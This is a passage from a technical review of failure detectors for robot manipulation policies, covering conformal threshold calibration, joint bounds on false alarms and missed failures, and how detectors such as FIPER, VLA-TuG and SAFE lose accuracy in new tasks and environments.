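A constant threshold has to lie above almost every normal score from beginning to end. If successful rollouts usually score low at the start and higher later, a failure in the first few seconds can stay below the threshold even though its score is unusual for that moment. FIPER and FAIL-Detect, a detector that Xu, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, therefore use time-varying bands.

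Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, set out the construction for a monitor that tracks objects and compares their paths with demonstrations. They divide the calibration rollouts into groups $A$ and $B$. Group $A$ gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment and a width $w(t)$. The width can be the same throughout or larger at moments when the rollouts in $A$ differ more from one another. For each rollout $j$ in group $B$, they then compute the largest deviation from the average, measured in units of the width:

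$$h_j = \max_t \frac{|S_t^{(j)} - \mu_t|}{w(t)}.$$

The threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + h\,w(t)$, where $h$ is the conformal quantile of these values, chosen by the same ranking rule as before. Taking the maximum over time before ranking is essential because it makes the false-alarm rate apply to the whole rollout. The bound is slightly conservative because $h_j$ counts deviations in both directions, while only high scores raise an alarm.

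The extra flexibility uses up data. Dividing 50 successes equally leaves only 25 to set the level. At a 5% target, the ranking rule then selects the highest of those 25 values. With fewer than 38 successes in total, an equal split gives no finite band.

FIPER has two such bands, one for unfamiliar images and one for uncertain actions, and raises an alarm only when both scores are too high. This preserves the bound on the false-alarm rate, because two conditions cannot occur together more often than either occurs alone. If either score could raise the alarm by itself, two 5% bounds would guarantee only a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

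Published monitors often depart from the exact procedure, and the departures can be large enough to matter:

- FIPER's best overall results come from a simpler threshold, which takes the quantile of the scores separately at each moment. The guarantee does not cover this version. If a rollout had 20 independent moments, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of successes would have at least one. Real scores are correlated over time, so the actual share is lower. Across the five tasks, some of them under changed conditions, the simpler threshold detected 91% of failures with false alarms in 35% of successes. The band detected 72% with false alarms in 16%.
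- FIPER trains its novelty score on the same rollouts that it uses for calibration, although the proof requires separate ones. A network usually finds its own training data less novel than new data, so this tends to make the threshold too low.
- On the two real tasks, FIPER had ten successes for calibration and targets from 1% to 10%. With ten successes, the exact constant-threshold rule gives a finite value only at the 10% target.
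- Rolland and colleagues use the plain quantile of the calibration values without the "+1" in the formula for $k$. With 20 rollouts and a 5% target, they would pick the 19th value instead of the 20th, and the average false-alarm rate would be 9.5% instead of 4.8%. They acknowledge that the difference matters at their sample sizes, a few tens of demonstrations, and that the stated level is only indicative.
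- Wagh and colleagues started from a conformal threshold, but recognised that its guarantee need not hold for scenes that earlier skills had changed. They therefore fixed the alarm setting on stored rollouts, where it detected 95% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 7%. These are measured rates rather than bounds, and choosing a setting on the data that then supply its error rates tends to make the rates look better than they are.

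The source of the successful runs used for calibration matters too. Rolland and colleagues calibrate on expert demonstrations. A policy usually moves differently from a human expert even when it succeeds, so its rollouts may not be exchangeable with the demonstrations, even in the same kitchen.

### Failures that the bound does not cover

All of these bounds limit how often the monitor interrupts a robot that would have finished its task, but none of them limits how often the monitor misses a failure.

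If random numbers replaced the progress score and the threshold were calibrated on 50 successes, the false-alarm rate would still average 3.9%, satisfying the guarantee, but the monitor would detect only 3.9% of failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* notes that a bound on missed failures would require recorded failures, which FIPER does not use because they are dangerous to produce and too varied to collect in full.

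This gap is serious for a certifier. A false alarm in the kitchen wastes time, but a missed failure leaves the robot in a state the alarm was supposed to end. If protection depends on the alarm, the missed-detection rate matters more than the false-alarm rate.

### Bounding false alarms and missed failures together

Podolinsky and colleagues bound the rates of false alarms and timely detections for VLA-TuG, a small network that reads a VLA's internal activations and outputs a failure score at every step. Their calibration method, Learn-then-Test, would work equally well with a progress score. The developer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and a minimum timely-detection rate $\beta$. A detection is timely if the first alarm comes by the time the failure becomes apparent. The method looks for thresholds that meet both targets with at least 90% confidence over the choice of calibration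 set. Split conformal prediction does not provide this confidence for a particular threshold.

Learn-then-Test treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to reject, namely that the threshold violates at least one target. Let $F$ be the number of false alarms among $n_s$ calibration successes, and $L$ the number of late or missing alarms among $n_f$ calibration failures. The two p-values are

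$$p_1 = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n_s, \alpha) \le F\big), \qquad p_2 = P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n_f, 1-\beta) \le L\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Bin}(n, r)$ is the number of errors in $n$ independent rollouts with error rate $r$. A small value means that so few errors would be unlikely if the true rate were at or beyond its limit. The larger of the two values counts, so a threshold has to pass both tests.

Some of the 181 candidate thresholds could pass by luck, so the procedure divides the permitted 10% risk equally among 40 starting points, or 0.25% each. From each starting point, it tests successively higher thresholds until one fails. It then selects the passing threshold with the most timely detections in the calibration set, or returns no threshold if none passed.

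Suppose the calibration set has 80 successes and 100 failures, close to the size used in the simulated runs, and the targets are at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% timely detections. A threshold passes only if at most 6 of the 80 successes have an alarm and at least 50 of the 100 failures have a timely one. The monitor must therefore perform much better on the calibration set than the targets require. For a false-alarm target of 10%, the limit would be a single false alarm in 80 successes.

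The table shows the results of the 14 simulated runs. Podolinsky and colleagues paired each false-alarm target with the highest detection target that the procedure could certify in at least half of the runs. The last column comes from new episodes of the same tasks.

| False alarms, at most | Timely detections, at least | Runs with no valid threshold | Measured false-alarm rate in the remaining runs |
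|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no target qualified | 14 of 14 | none |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 10.4% |
| 25% | 35% | 6 of 14 | 12.4% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 15.2% |
| 40% | 55% | 4 of 14 | 24.1% |
| 50% | 65% | 4 of 14 | 31.1% |

Both targets held on these episodes in every run that had a valid threshold. They may not hold on new tasks, because the guarantee again assumes exchangeability. Requiring this confidence also meant catching fewer failures in time. At the 20% target, the certified thresholds caught 58% of them, while the ordinary conformal thresholds, averaged over all 14 runs, caught 73%.

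The method could certify only weak claims. The loosest pair of targets allows a false alarm in half of all successes and a late or missing alarm in a third of all failures. Stricter detection targets would have left more runs without a threshold. Still, an explicit refusal to set a threshold is more useful to a certifier than a threshold that meets a false-alarm target but misses most failures. A refusal can mean that the calibration set is too small, which more rollouts would fix, or that the score separates failures from successes too poorly for any threshold to meet both targets. In the second case, only a better score or looser targets would help.

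### The failures that joint calibration needs

Each calibration set in the simulated runs contained 158 to 209 rollouts, including 92 to 120 failures. Each failure needed a label for the time when it became apparent or when a human operator would have taken over. Gemini, Google's vision-language model, supplied these labels from video at about one cent per failed episode. The guarantee depends on the labels being accurate, because a label that is too late can make a late alarm count as timely.

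Labels are easy to collect, but a good policy rarely fails. If a policy failed in 1% of attempts, collecting 100 failures would take about 10,000 attempts. The policy in these runs failed much more often, in 1,258 of 2,180 episodes. On the real robot, the policy also failed often, and successes were scarce. Podolinsky and colleagues did not attempt joint calibration there because each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes.

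An alarm can also come before the visible failure and still be too late to help. *RESCUE* (2026) looked for the last state from which an intervention could still save a failing rollout. With a scripted recovery as the intervention, 33 of 66 failures had such a state, at a median of step 64 out of 220. Across four policy settings, alarms often came after the last recoverable state. A detection target based on the visible failure can therefore overstate how many rollouts the alarm could save.

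The mix of failures also matters, so a bound on missed failures applies only to a particular policy with its particular mix. Only 14% of the 1,258 failures were stalls, in which the robot got stuck or made no progress, while in 37% it acted on the wrong object. A monitor that caught every stall in time and nothing else would detect 14% of failures, too few to meet any of the certified targets. The same monitor could do very well on a robot whose failures were mostly stalls.

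With both rates bounded, one can also bound the share of alarms that are true. If a share $\pi$ of attempts fails, this share is at least

$$\frac{\beta\pi}{\beta\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

For the targets of 20% and 35%, Podolinsky and colleagues report a lower bound of 71% on the share of alarms that are true. The bound is this high because more than half of their calibration rollouts were failures. For a policy that fails in 1% of attempts, the same targets would guarantee only that at least 1.7% of alarms are true.

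## What tests in changed conditions have found

The error rates discussed so far depend on new rollouts resembling the calibration rollouts. Several teams have run tests where they differ, but most tested failure detectors that use a policy's activations or planned movements. Only Wagh and colleagues tested a score of task progress, so the other studies provide only indirect evidence about progress monitors.

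A fair before-and-after comparison keeps the monitor, the policy and the measure the same and changes only the conditions. Few published figures meet that standard.

### From a simulator to a real arm

Wagh and colleagues' monitor reached an AUROC of 0.903 in simulation. They scored each chain of skills with a version of the monitor that had not been trained on it. But the ten chains reorder the same 13 skills in three kitchens, so the figure measures performance only on new sequences of familiar skills.

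Wagh and colleagues ran the real-world test on a Franka arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from Physical Intelligence. They tested three chains of three skills, such as putting a cup or a bowl on a plate, with 15 trials per chain. They write that the monitor ran unchanged from simulation, but they had fitted its small output network on rollouts of the same real objects. The test therefore shows how well the design works on a real arm, but not how well a monitor trained only in simulation would work there.

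The monitor looked nearly perfect on the rollouts used to fit it, but Wagh and colleagues reject that result because of data leakage. On episodes left out of the fitting, the AUROC was 0.625, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.79. When they left out a whole chain, so that the objects were new as well, it was 0.672, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.83. The second interval just excludes 0.5, but a significance test gave p ≈ 0.12, and they treat neither value as distinguishable from chance. New objects are unlikely to have made the monitor's job easier, so the higher score is probably noise. The monitor caught 50% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 26%, whereas an alarm that went off at random in 26% of rollouts would catch 26% of failures.

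Wagh and colleagues attribute the weak result to the outside camera's poor view of failed grasps and dropped objects. This is plausible, because the typical failure in simulation was a stall, which is visible from outside, but they have not tested it. The policy, tasks and alarm rule also differed between simulation and the real arm, so the drop from 0.903 to 0.625 doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the simulator. The drop from nearly perfect to 0.625 is easier to interpret because the arm, camera and tasks were the same. Most of the apparent accuracy on the real arm came from testing the monitor on the data used to fit it.

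### New tasks for the same robot

Podolinsky and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison. They trained their activation-based detector, VLA-TuG, on some tasks, then scored it on new episodes of those tasks and on unseen tasks, using the same policy and measure for both. The measure is the share of failures that the detector catches in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100, and random alarms score at most 20.

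The largest test used 2,180 episodes of 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a benchmark derived from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. The policy was NVIDIA's GR00T. Podolinsky and colleagues held out individual tasks, then all tasks with a particular combination of skill, objects and layout, and finally entire skills, such as stacking. They also collected 399 rollouts of eight tasks on a real Kinova arm and held out each task in turn. Of these rollouts, 254 were failures.

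They also tested other detectors on the same splits. One was SAFE (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), which also uses the policy's activations. Its training labels every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, while VLA-TuG learns only from the part before the failure. The SAFE figures below are for its recurrent-network version and come from a re-implementation by Podolinsky and colleagues. The last column is for the Mahalanobis distance, a simple statistical method that measures whether the current activations are closer to those from failed or successful training rollouts.

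| Held out | VLA-TuG, seen → unseen | SAFE, seen → unseen | Mahalanobis distance, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual tasks, simulated** | 67.9 → 40.2 | 64.6 → 40.4 | 69.6 → 30.6 |
| **Combinations, simulated** | 67.0 → 47.0 | 64.7 → 41.2 | 64.4 → 22.3 |
| **Entire skills, simulated** | 67.8 → 39.0 | 62.5 → 30.1 | 71.2 → 15.9 |
| **Individual tasks, real arm** | 47.6 → 25.8 | 44.5 → 25.1 | 43.0 → 19.6 |

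All three methods lost much of their accuracy. On familiar tasks, the simple distance was about as good as the trained networks, and for entire skills it was the best of the three. On unseen skills, it scored below the best that random alarms could achieve. A developer who chose a detector by its score on familiar tasks could therefore pick the one that performs worst on new tasks.

The kind of novelty was a poor predictor of how much performance fell. VLA-TuG scored about the same on individual new tasks and new skills, and highest on new combinations. Podolinsky and colleagues, however, rank individual new tasks as the mildest shift, new combinations as intermediate, and new skills as the most severe, and they describe the decline as gradual.

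On the real arm, a score of 25.8 is only slightly better than random alarms. VLA-TuG's lead over SAFE there is too small to matter, since it reverses when the labelled failure times are moved one second later. VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, but on new real tasks its accuracy, averaged over failure types, fell from 54.3% to 21.7%. Guessing would score 20%, so a robot that used the prediction to choose its recovery would be choosing almost at random.

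STAC, Agia's measure of conflicting plans, scored about as well on the new simulated tasks as on the seen ones, and sometimes better. But it scored only 21 to 26 on the seen LIBERO-X tasks, so its accuracy could not have fallen much.

### Whether the stated error rates held

A threshold calibrated on familiar tasks is also less reliable on new ones. Podolinsky and colleagues set ordinary conformal thresholds for a 20% false-alarm rate. Over 14 runs on LIBERO-X, the measured rate averaged 19.2% on familiar tasks and 37.2% on unseen ones, while the share of failures caught in time fell from 72.9% to 61.8%. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would catch even fewer failures in time.

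Their joint calibration, which sets a limit on false alarms and a minimum for timely detections, did better, but their paper describes the result in two ways. In the introduction, they write that the false-alarm target held on unseen tasks in 40 to 86% of certified runs, compared with 0 to 21% for the baselines. In the abstract, they give the 86% as the figure for the bounds on both missed detections and false alarms.

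The detailed results support the introduction. The 86% means that the false-alarm target held in 6 of 7 certified runs when it was set at 15%. The detection target held in 5 of those 7 runs. Podolinsky and colleagues do not report how often both targets held in the same run, but their separate counts show that both held in at most 75% of certified runs at any setting (6 of 8 runs, at the 25% target).

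The procedure found a valid threshold in none of the 14 runs at the 10% target and in 7 to 10 of them at the other targets. If six of eight certified runs succeed, then six of 14 attempts to calibrate a monitor have succeeded. The 14 runs cover only ten different sets of unseen tasks, because the three runs with new individual tasks share one set and the three with new combinations share another.

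The range of 0 to 21% for the baselines applies only to ordinary conformal thresholds at targets from 15 to 50%. A time-varying band met the 15% target in 29% of runs. Joint calibration gave no threshold at the 10% target, which the ordinary threshold met in 50% of runs and the band in 36%. The baseline percentages are also based on all 14 runs, including those in which joint calibration set no threshold.

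Much of the advantage of joint calibration seems to come from its safety margin. With a 20% false-alarm target, it produced 15.5% false alarms and 37.0% timely detections on unseen tasks. The ordinary threshold with a 10% target produced almost the same results, 15.6% and 35.3%, though the averages cover different numbers of runs (7 and 14). A developer could get a similar margin by setting the ordinary method's target to half the false-alarm rate that the application tolerates. With either method, the developer can't tell beforehand whether the margin is large enough for a particular new task.

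### Changed images

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) changed only what the policy saw. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes per condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle reduced the number of successful episodes from 57 to 17. They then fitted a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The probe converts a weighted sum of one layer's activations into a probability.

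The probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 under the occlusion used to fit it. Without refitting, it reached 0.689 under camera jitter, which shifts the image sideways or vertically. Both values come from comparing steps within failed episodes, so they measure how reliably the score is higher near the failure than earlier in the same episode, not how well the probe can tell a failed episode from a successful one.

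The 0.972 is probably too high an estimate even for that narrower job. Mahato and Ren used separate runs for fitting and testing, but with the same tasks, start states and random seed, so a test episode could closely resemble one used for fitting. They acknowledge this and do not present the result as prediction on independent episodes. The labels may also have raised the score. When the simulator logged no earlier mistake in a failed episode, the failure time was the time limit, so a simple step counter would rank that episode's final steps perfectly. The jitter test uses the same tasks and start states too, so 0.689 does not estimate performance in a new kitchen either.

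The AUROC of a simpler probe fell much less. This probe measured how far the activations lay along the line between the average successful and the average failed episode, and its AUROC was 0.654 under occlusion and 0.635 under jitter. As with STAC, this stability is of limited use because the AUROC was so low to begin with.

Despite its good ranking, the probe also gave frequent warnings. With unaltered images, it started an average of 3.32 warnings per episode, even though Mahato and Ren measured this on the same runs they had used to set the threshold. Some of the warnings may have been justified, since the policy failed in 43 of 100 unaltered episodes. But the threshold was the 95th percentile of single-step scores, which does not limit the number of rollouts with an alarm.

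A colour shift produced no failures in 100 episodes, so that condition does not test failure detection. The result is puzzling, given the 43 failures with unaltered colours.

### Changes that cost little accuracy

Some detectors kept most of their accuracy. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a detector that adds small random changes to the weights of several copies of a policy, then measures how much the copies' planned movements differ. The copies should plan similar movements when the training data determine the right movement well, and disagree in unfamiliar situations. The method doesn't require training a separate network, but it does need a threshold and a suitable size for the random changes.

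One test used $\pi_{0.5}$ on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects' positions, their appearance or the surroundings. The mean AUROC across twelve sets of 500 rollouts was 0.866, ranging from 0.640 to 0.961.

For the ten long tasks called LIBERO-10, there is also a figure for the original conditions:

| Condition | Policy success | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 95.4% | 0.892 | not reported |
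| **New object positions** | 11.0% | 0.852 | 0.665 |
| **New surroundings** | 70.8% | 0.872 | 0.713 |
| **New object appearance** | 66.6% | 0.878 | 0.689 |

When the objects were moved, the policy failed almost completely, but the detector's AUROC fell by only 0.04. This is the case in which a monitor is most useful. The comparison is close to fair, though two choices bias it in opposite directions. Lee and Har used two versions of the policy for the original conditions and five for the others, which slightly favours the shifted results. They also chose the size of the random changes to maximise the score in the original conditions, which favours that score (0.892).

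The alarm did less well than the ranking. Lee and Har set the thresholds on 50 successful rollouts in the original conditions and left them unchanged. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, averaged 0.760 over all 12 sets, where guessing would give 0.5. It was lower on the three LIBERO-10 sets. A detector can therefore still rank rollouts well when its old threshold no longer separates failures from successes well.

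The lowest AUROC, 0.640, came from moving the objects in tasks about handling different objects. Some of the highest scores are based on few failures. When only the objects' appearance changed in the tasks about spatial relations, the policy succeeded in 97.8% of attempts, so the AUROC of 0.947 depends on 11 failures. Two novelty detectors in the same tests were far less consistent, with one ranging from 0.362 to 0.948 and the other from 0.542 to 0.968.

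Lee and Har also tested a real arm that had learned to put a green cup in a box. The AUROC was 0.750 with the green cup, over 30 rollouts with 10 failures, and 0.862 with a black cup, over 50 rollouts with 20 failures. The unfamiliar cup probably did not improve detection. The green-cup test again used fewer versions of the policy, and both samples are small. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.55 to 0.95 for the green cup and 0.75 to 0.97 for the black one. One of the novelty detectors reached 0.948 with the black cup, so the method that was steadiest in simulation was not the best on this arm.

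Robometer's progress score also tracked time closely in places not in its training data, but this is weak evidence of how well it would detect failures there.

### Results without an unshifted baseline

Readers cannot tell from a high score under shift alone how much accuracy a monitor lost because of the shift. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) tested a detector on 1,400 rollouts of OpenVLA, 649 of which failed. The rollouts covered seven kinds of change, including background, lighting, camera position, object layout and the wording of the instruction. The detector first classifies the kind of change and then estimates the risk of failure from the robot's movements and the policy's activations. Each test used a task that the detector had not trained on. The AUROC was 0.685 after 10 actions, 0.768 after 30 and 0.850 after 60. Rollouts could last up to 220 actions.

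The detector had good accuracy on unseen tasks, but the test doesn't show how it would perform on a new kind of change, because all seven kinds tested were in the training data. Knowing the kind of change helps predict failure, since the policy failed in 77.5% of rollouts with a changed camera and 27.5% with a changed layout. The predicted kind of change alone gave an AUROC of 0.674.

On the same splits, Zhu and colleagues measured SAFE's AUROC on unseen tasks after 60 actions. It was 0.806 for one version and 0.741 for the version with a recurrent network. They had retrained both versions on the same shifted rollouts as their own detector, so these values are not comparable with the SAFE figures from Podolinsky and colleagues.

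The false-alarm rate depended strongly on which threshold crossings counted as alarms. When Zhu and colleagues used only the score after exactly 60 actions, the detector flagged 70.7% of eventual failures and 12.5% of eventual successes. Counting any earlier crossing as well raised these rates to 83.5% of failures and 50.7% of successes. A monitor that interrupts the robot at its first alarm would behave like the second case. The detector's first stage would also have classified 216 of the 1,400 shifted rollouts as ordinary, and 45 of these failed without ever receiving a risk score.

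*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs no recorded failures and raises an alarm if either of two signals is too high. The signals are the distance between the policy's current activations and those on its training data, and the disagreement between successive plans. The paper tests the detector on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark with changed scenes, and on six real tasks with about 80 rollouts per policy.

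The reported metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a detector finds most failures with few false alarms. On LIBERO-Plus, it averaged 0.94 for a policy called X-VLA and 0.72 for $\pi_{0.5}$. These values can't be compared directly with AUROC values, because a random detector scores roughly the share of rollouts that fail. That share varies with the policy, so the difference between 0.94 and 0.72 does not by itself show that the detector works better with X-VLA.

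Detectors can be compared fairly on the same rollouts, and in these comparisons the move from simulation to real tasks reversed the order of STAC and VLA-FAIL. With X-VLA in simulation, STAC was the best method, averaging 1.00 against 0.94 for VLA-FAIL. On the six real tasks with the same type of policy, STAC averaged 0.48 and VLA-FAIL 0.94, so a developer who had chosen between them in simulation would have picked the worse one for the real robot. STAC scored 0.18 on one of the real tasks, which involved a drawer.

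VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because the policy's activations and plans then look normal. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which matters for progress monitoring, and say that robots working near people cannot rely on VLA-FAIL's predictions alone for safety.

### The results side by side

Values in the table can be compared within a row but not between rows, even where both are AUROCs, because some studies rank whole rollouts, others rank short windows or single steps, and the share and type of failures differ. Podolinsky and colleagues' comparisons between seen and unseen tasks are like for like. The comparison on Wagh and colleagues' real arm of the two novelty-free measures that matter for leakage is also like for like, but it shows the effect of leakage rather than of a new environment.

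| Study and change | Test size | Before | After | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wagh and colleagues:** simulator to real arm | 45 real trials | AUROC 0.903 | 0.625 and 0.672 | No; policy, tasks and alarm rule changed too |
| **Wagh and colleagues:** fitting data to held-out episodes, real arm | 45 trials | nearly perfect | AUROC 0.625 | Yes, for leakage |
| **Podolinsky and colleagues:** new skills, VLA-TuG | 2,180 episodes in all | 67.8 of 100 | 39.0 | Yes |
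| **Podolinsky and colleagues:** new skills, SAFE | same episodes | 62.5 of 100 | 30.1 | Yes; re-implemented |
| **Podolinsky and colleagues:** new real tasks, VLA-TuG | 399 rollouts in all | 47.6 of 100 | 25.8 | Yes, but noisy |
| **Podolinsky and colleagues:** ordinary threshold, 20% target | 14 runs | 19.2% false alarms | 37.2% | Yes |
| **Mahato and Ren:** occlusion to camera jitter | 100 episodes per condition | AUROC 0.972 | 0.689 | Partly; same probe, but shared start states inflate the first value |
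| **Lee and Har:** LIBERO-10, three changes | 500 rollouts per change | AUROC 0.892 | 0.852 to 0.878 | Nearly; two policy versions before, five after |
| **Lee and Har:** green to black cup, real arm | 30 and 50 rollouts | AUROC 0.750 | 0.862 | No; different settings and few failures |
| **Zhu and colleagues:** seven changes, unseen tasks | 1,400 rollouts | none | AUROC 0.850 | No baseline |
| **Seligmann and colleagues:** LIBERO-Plus | two policies | none | precision-recall area 0.94 and 0.72 | No baseline |

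## Why accuracy is lost in a new environment and what recalibration can restore

A monitor can lose accuracy in a new kitchen for several reasons that look alike in test results. The reason determines whether a new alarm threshold will help or whether the monitor needs new training data or another sensor.

### A cue that only accompanied failure

Suppose that every stall in the training data, and no success, happened in front of an open drawer. A model that lowers its score whenever a drawer is open then separates stalls from successes perfectly, even if it ignores the arm. In a kitchen where drawers usually stay open, the model interrupts runs that are going well. It also raises no alarm when the arm stalls behind a kettle with the drawer closed.

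Training favours such a cue if it was more reliable in the training data than the real evidence. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, analyse a linear model that makes this precise. In its smallest version, $y$ is the true progress, $x_1$ is the evidence from the bowl, and $x_2$ is a cue such as the arm's posture:

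$$y = x_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad x_2 = y + a\,\eta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are independent noise with variance 1, and only $a$, the unreliability of the cue, differs between kitchens. A model that predicts $(1-w)x_1 + w x_2$ has a mean squared error of $(1-w)^2 + w^2a^2$.

If $a=0.5$ in the training kitchen, the best weight is $w=0.8$, with an error of 0.2. Ignoring the cue would give an error of 1. If $a=2$ in the new kitchen, the trained model's error rises to 2.6, while ignoring the cue still gives an error of 1. More data from the old kitchen would not help, because 0.8 is already the best weight there.

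*Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026) examines state predictions computed from a VLA and finds that low prediction error accompanied success in one comparison but was misleading in another. Over 128 starting situations with two rollouts each, the mean error was 6.7 mm where both rollouts succeeded and 55.1 mm where both failed, which suggests that a large error could warn of failure. But one change of context reduced the mean error from 38.8 to 30.7 mm, while successes fell from 106 to 52 out of 128. The change also altered the geometry of the task, so the comparison does not isolate a cause.

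Several methods reduce a model's reliance on a known misleading cue. Checking whether they worked requires examples that break the usual pairing of cue and outcome, such as stalls with the drawer closed, and these are rare by definition. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested such corrections on image classifiers. Validation accuracy significantly overestimated test accuracy, probably because the validation data contained so few examples of the rare combinations, in one case only two.

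### Failures without visible evidence, and a changed mix

Some failures leave no evidence in the input. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) recorded a remotely controlled two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre. Their monitor scores how uncertain a learned model is about the robot's next camera images and joint-sensor readings. In one run, the score rose quickly before the robot dropped a cable, but returned to normal once the cable was out of view and the grippers were empty, as they often are in normal work.

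If failed grasps and successful placements produce the same distribution of inputs, any monitor will raise an alarm equally often for both. More generally, a monitor's detection rate for one kind of failure can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the input distributions for those failures and for successes. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A new kitchen can reduce the distance, for example if a kettle hides the plate from the camera.

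The effect of a changed mix of failures can be large. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of visible stalls but only 20% of failed grasps that the camera does not show. If 90% of failures are stalls, it detects

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 87.5\%$$

of all failures. In a kitchen where stalls make up 40% of failures and failed grasps 60%, it detects only 50%, with nothing in the model changed.

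An improvement to the policy can have the same effect. Suppose engineers reduce stalls from 90 to 8 per 1,000 attempts, while failed grasps rise from 10 to 12 because more attempts reach the grasp. The detection rate falls from 87.5% to 50%, so a certifier who compared only detection rates would prefer the old policy, even though the new one reduces undetected failures from 12.5 to 10 per 1,000 attempts.

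### States that nobody recorded

Once an alarm starts a recovery, the monitor affects the scenes it evaluates later. The recovery used by Wagh and colleagues restores the scene only approximately, and the resulting starting states almost never occur in ordinary rollouts. Wagh and colleagues also point out that their monitor can raise another alarm during the recovery. A false-alarm rate calibrated on rollouts without recoveries may therefore be wrong even in the same kitchen.

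Retries can cause a similar problem. In the cable run, Ward and colleagues' score rose during several abandoned attempts to grab a cable, although these were not failures. They attribute this to the small share of grab attempts in the training data. A recovery that retries grasps would produce many more such attempts. Updating the policy can also invalidate an unchanged monitor, because the new version can reach unfamiliar states.

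### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A change in the scale of the scores is the easiest problem to repair. Suppose the maximum alarm scores of successful rollouts are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.5, those of failures lie between 0.6 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.55. Evening light raises every score by 0.2. Every failure still scores higher than every success, so the AUROC remains 1, but half of the successes now trigger an alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes these false alarms and still detects every failure.

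Real shifts are rarely this simple. In Lee and Har's tests on long tasks, the ranking changed little but the old threshold performed poorly, so a new threshold might have recovered part of the loss. If the ranking itself has deteriorated, a new threshold can only reduce false alarms by missing more failures, or the reverse.

### What images without outcomes cannot establish

A developer can easily collect images from a new kitchen, but finding out which rollouts succeeded takes more work. A result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, makes clear what the images alone leave open. Let $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the shares of rollouts that a monitor $h$ classifies wrongly in the two environments, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of models from which the developer chose it. Then

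$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + D + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}}\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h') + \epsilon_{\text{new}}(h')\big].$$

Two models in $\mathcal{H}$ may disagree more often in one environment than in the other. The distance $D$ is the largest such difference in disagreement rate over all pairs of models. Computing $D$ requires only images. The last term, $\lambda$, is the combined error of the single model that does best across both environments.

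The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be that best model.

1. In the new environment, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{new}}(h^*) + P_{\text{new}}(h \ne h^*)$.
2. By the definition of $D$, the rate of disagreement is at most $P_{\text{old}}(h \ne h^*) + D$.
3. In the old environment, two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so $P_{\text{old}}(h \ne h^*) \le \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h^*)$. Adding the pieces gives the bound.

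Calculating $\lambda$ requires outcomes from the new environment, because it includes $\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h')$. Suppose a camera shows completed placing motions but never the bowl. In the old kitchen, 2% of these motions end with a dropped bowl. In the new kitchen the bowls are more slippery, and 50% do. The images are identical, so $D=0$. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of 2% in the old kitchen and 50% in the new one. The lowest joint error is $\lambda = 0.02 + 0.50 = 0.52$, so the bound is 54%, which is above the monitor's true error of 50%. If the new bowls were no more slippery than the old ones, the images would be the same but $\lambda$ would be 0.04.

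The bound is also of limited use when outcomes are available, because it combines false alarms and missed failures in one error. If a policy fails in 1% of attempts, a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of only 1%.

### Whether the better monitor stays better

Bounds based on distances between distributions allow accuracy in a new environment to vary widely. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much more regular pattern in experiments with more than 3,000 models, most of them image classifiers. They trained many different models on the same data, then measured each model's accuracy on familiar and on shifted data. In most of their comparisons, the results lay close to a line

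$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}),$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The share of variance that the line explained was 0.995 for a newly collected version of a standard image test, over 1,060 models. It was 0.975 for 39 models that estimated the pose of household objects under changed lighting and textures, the test closest to robotics.

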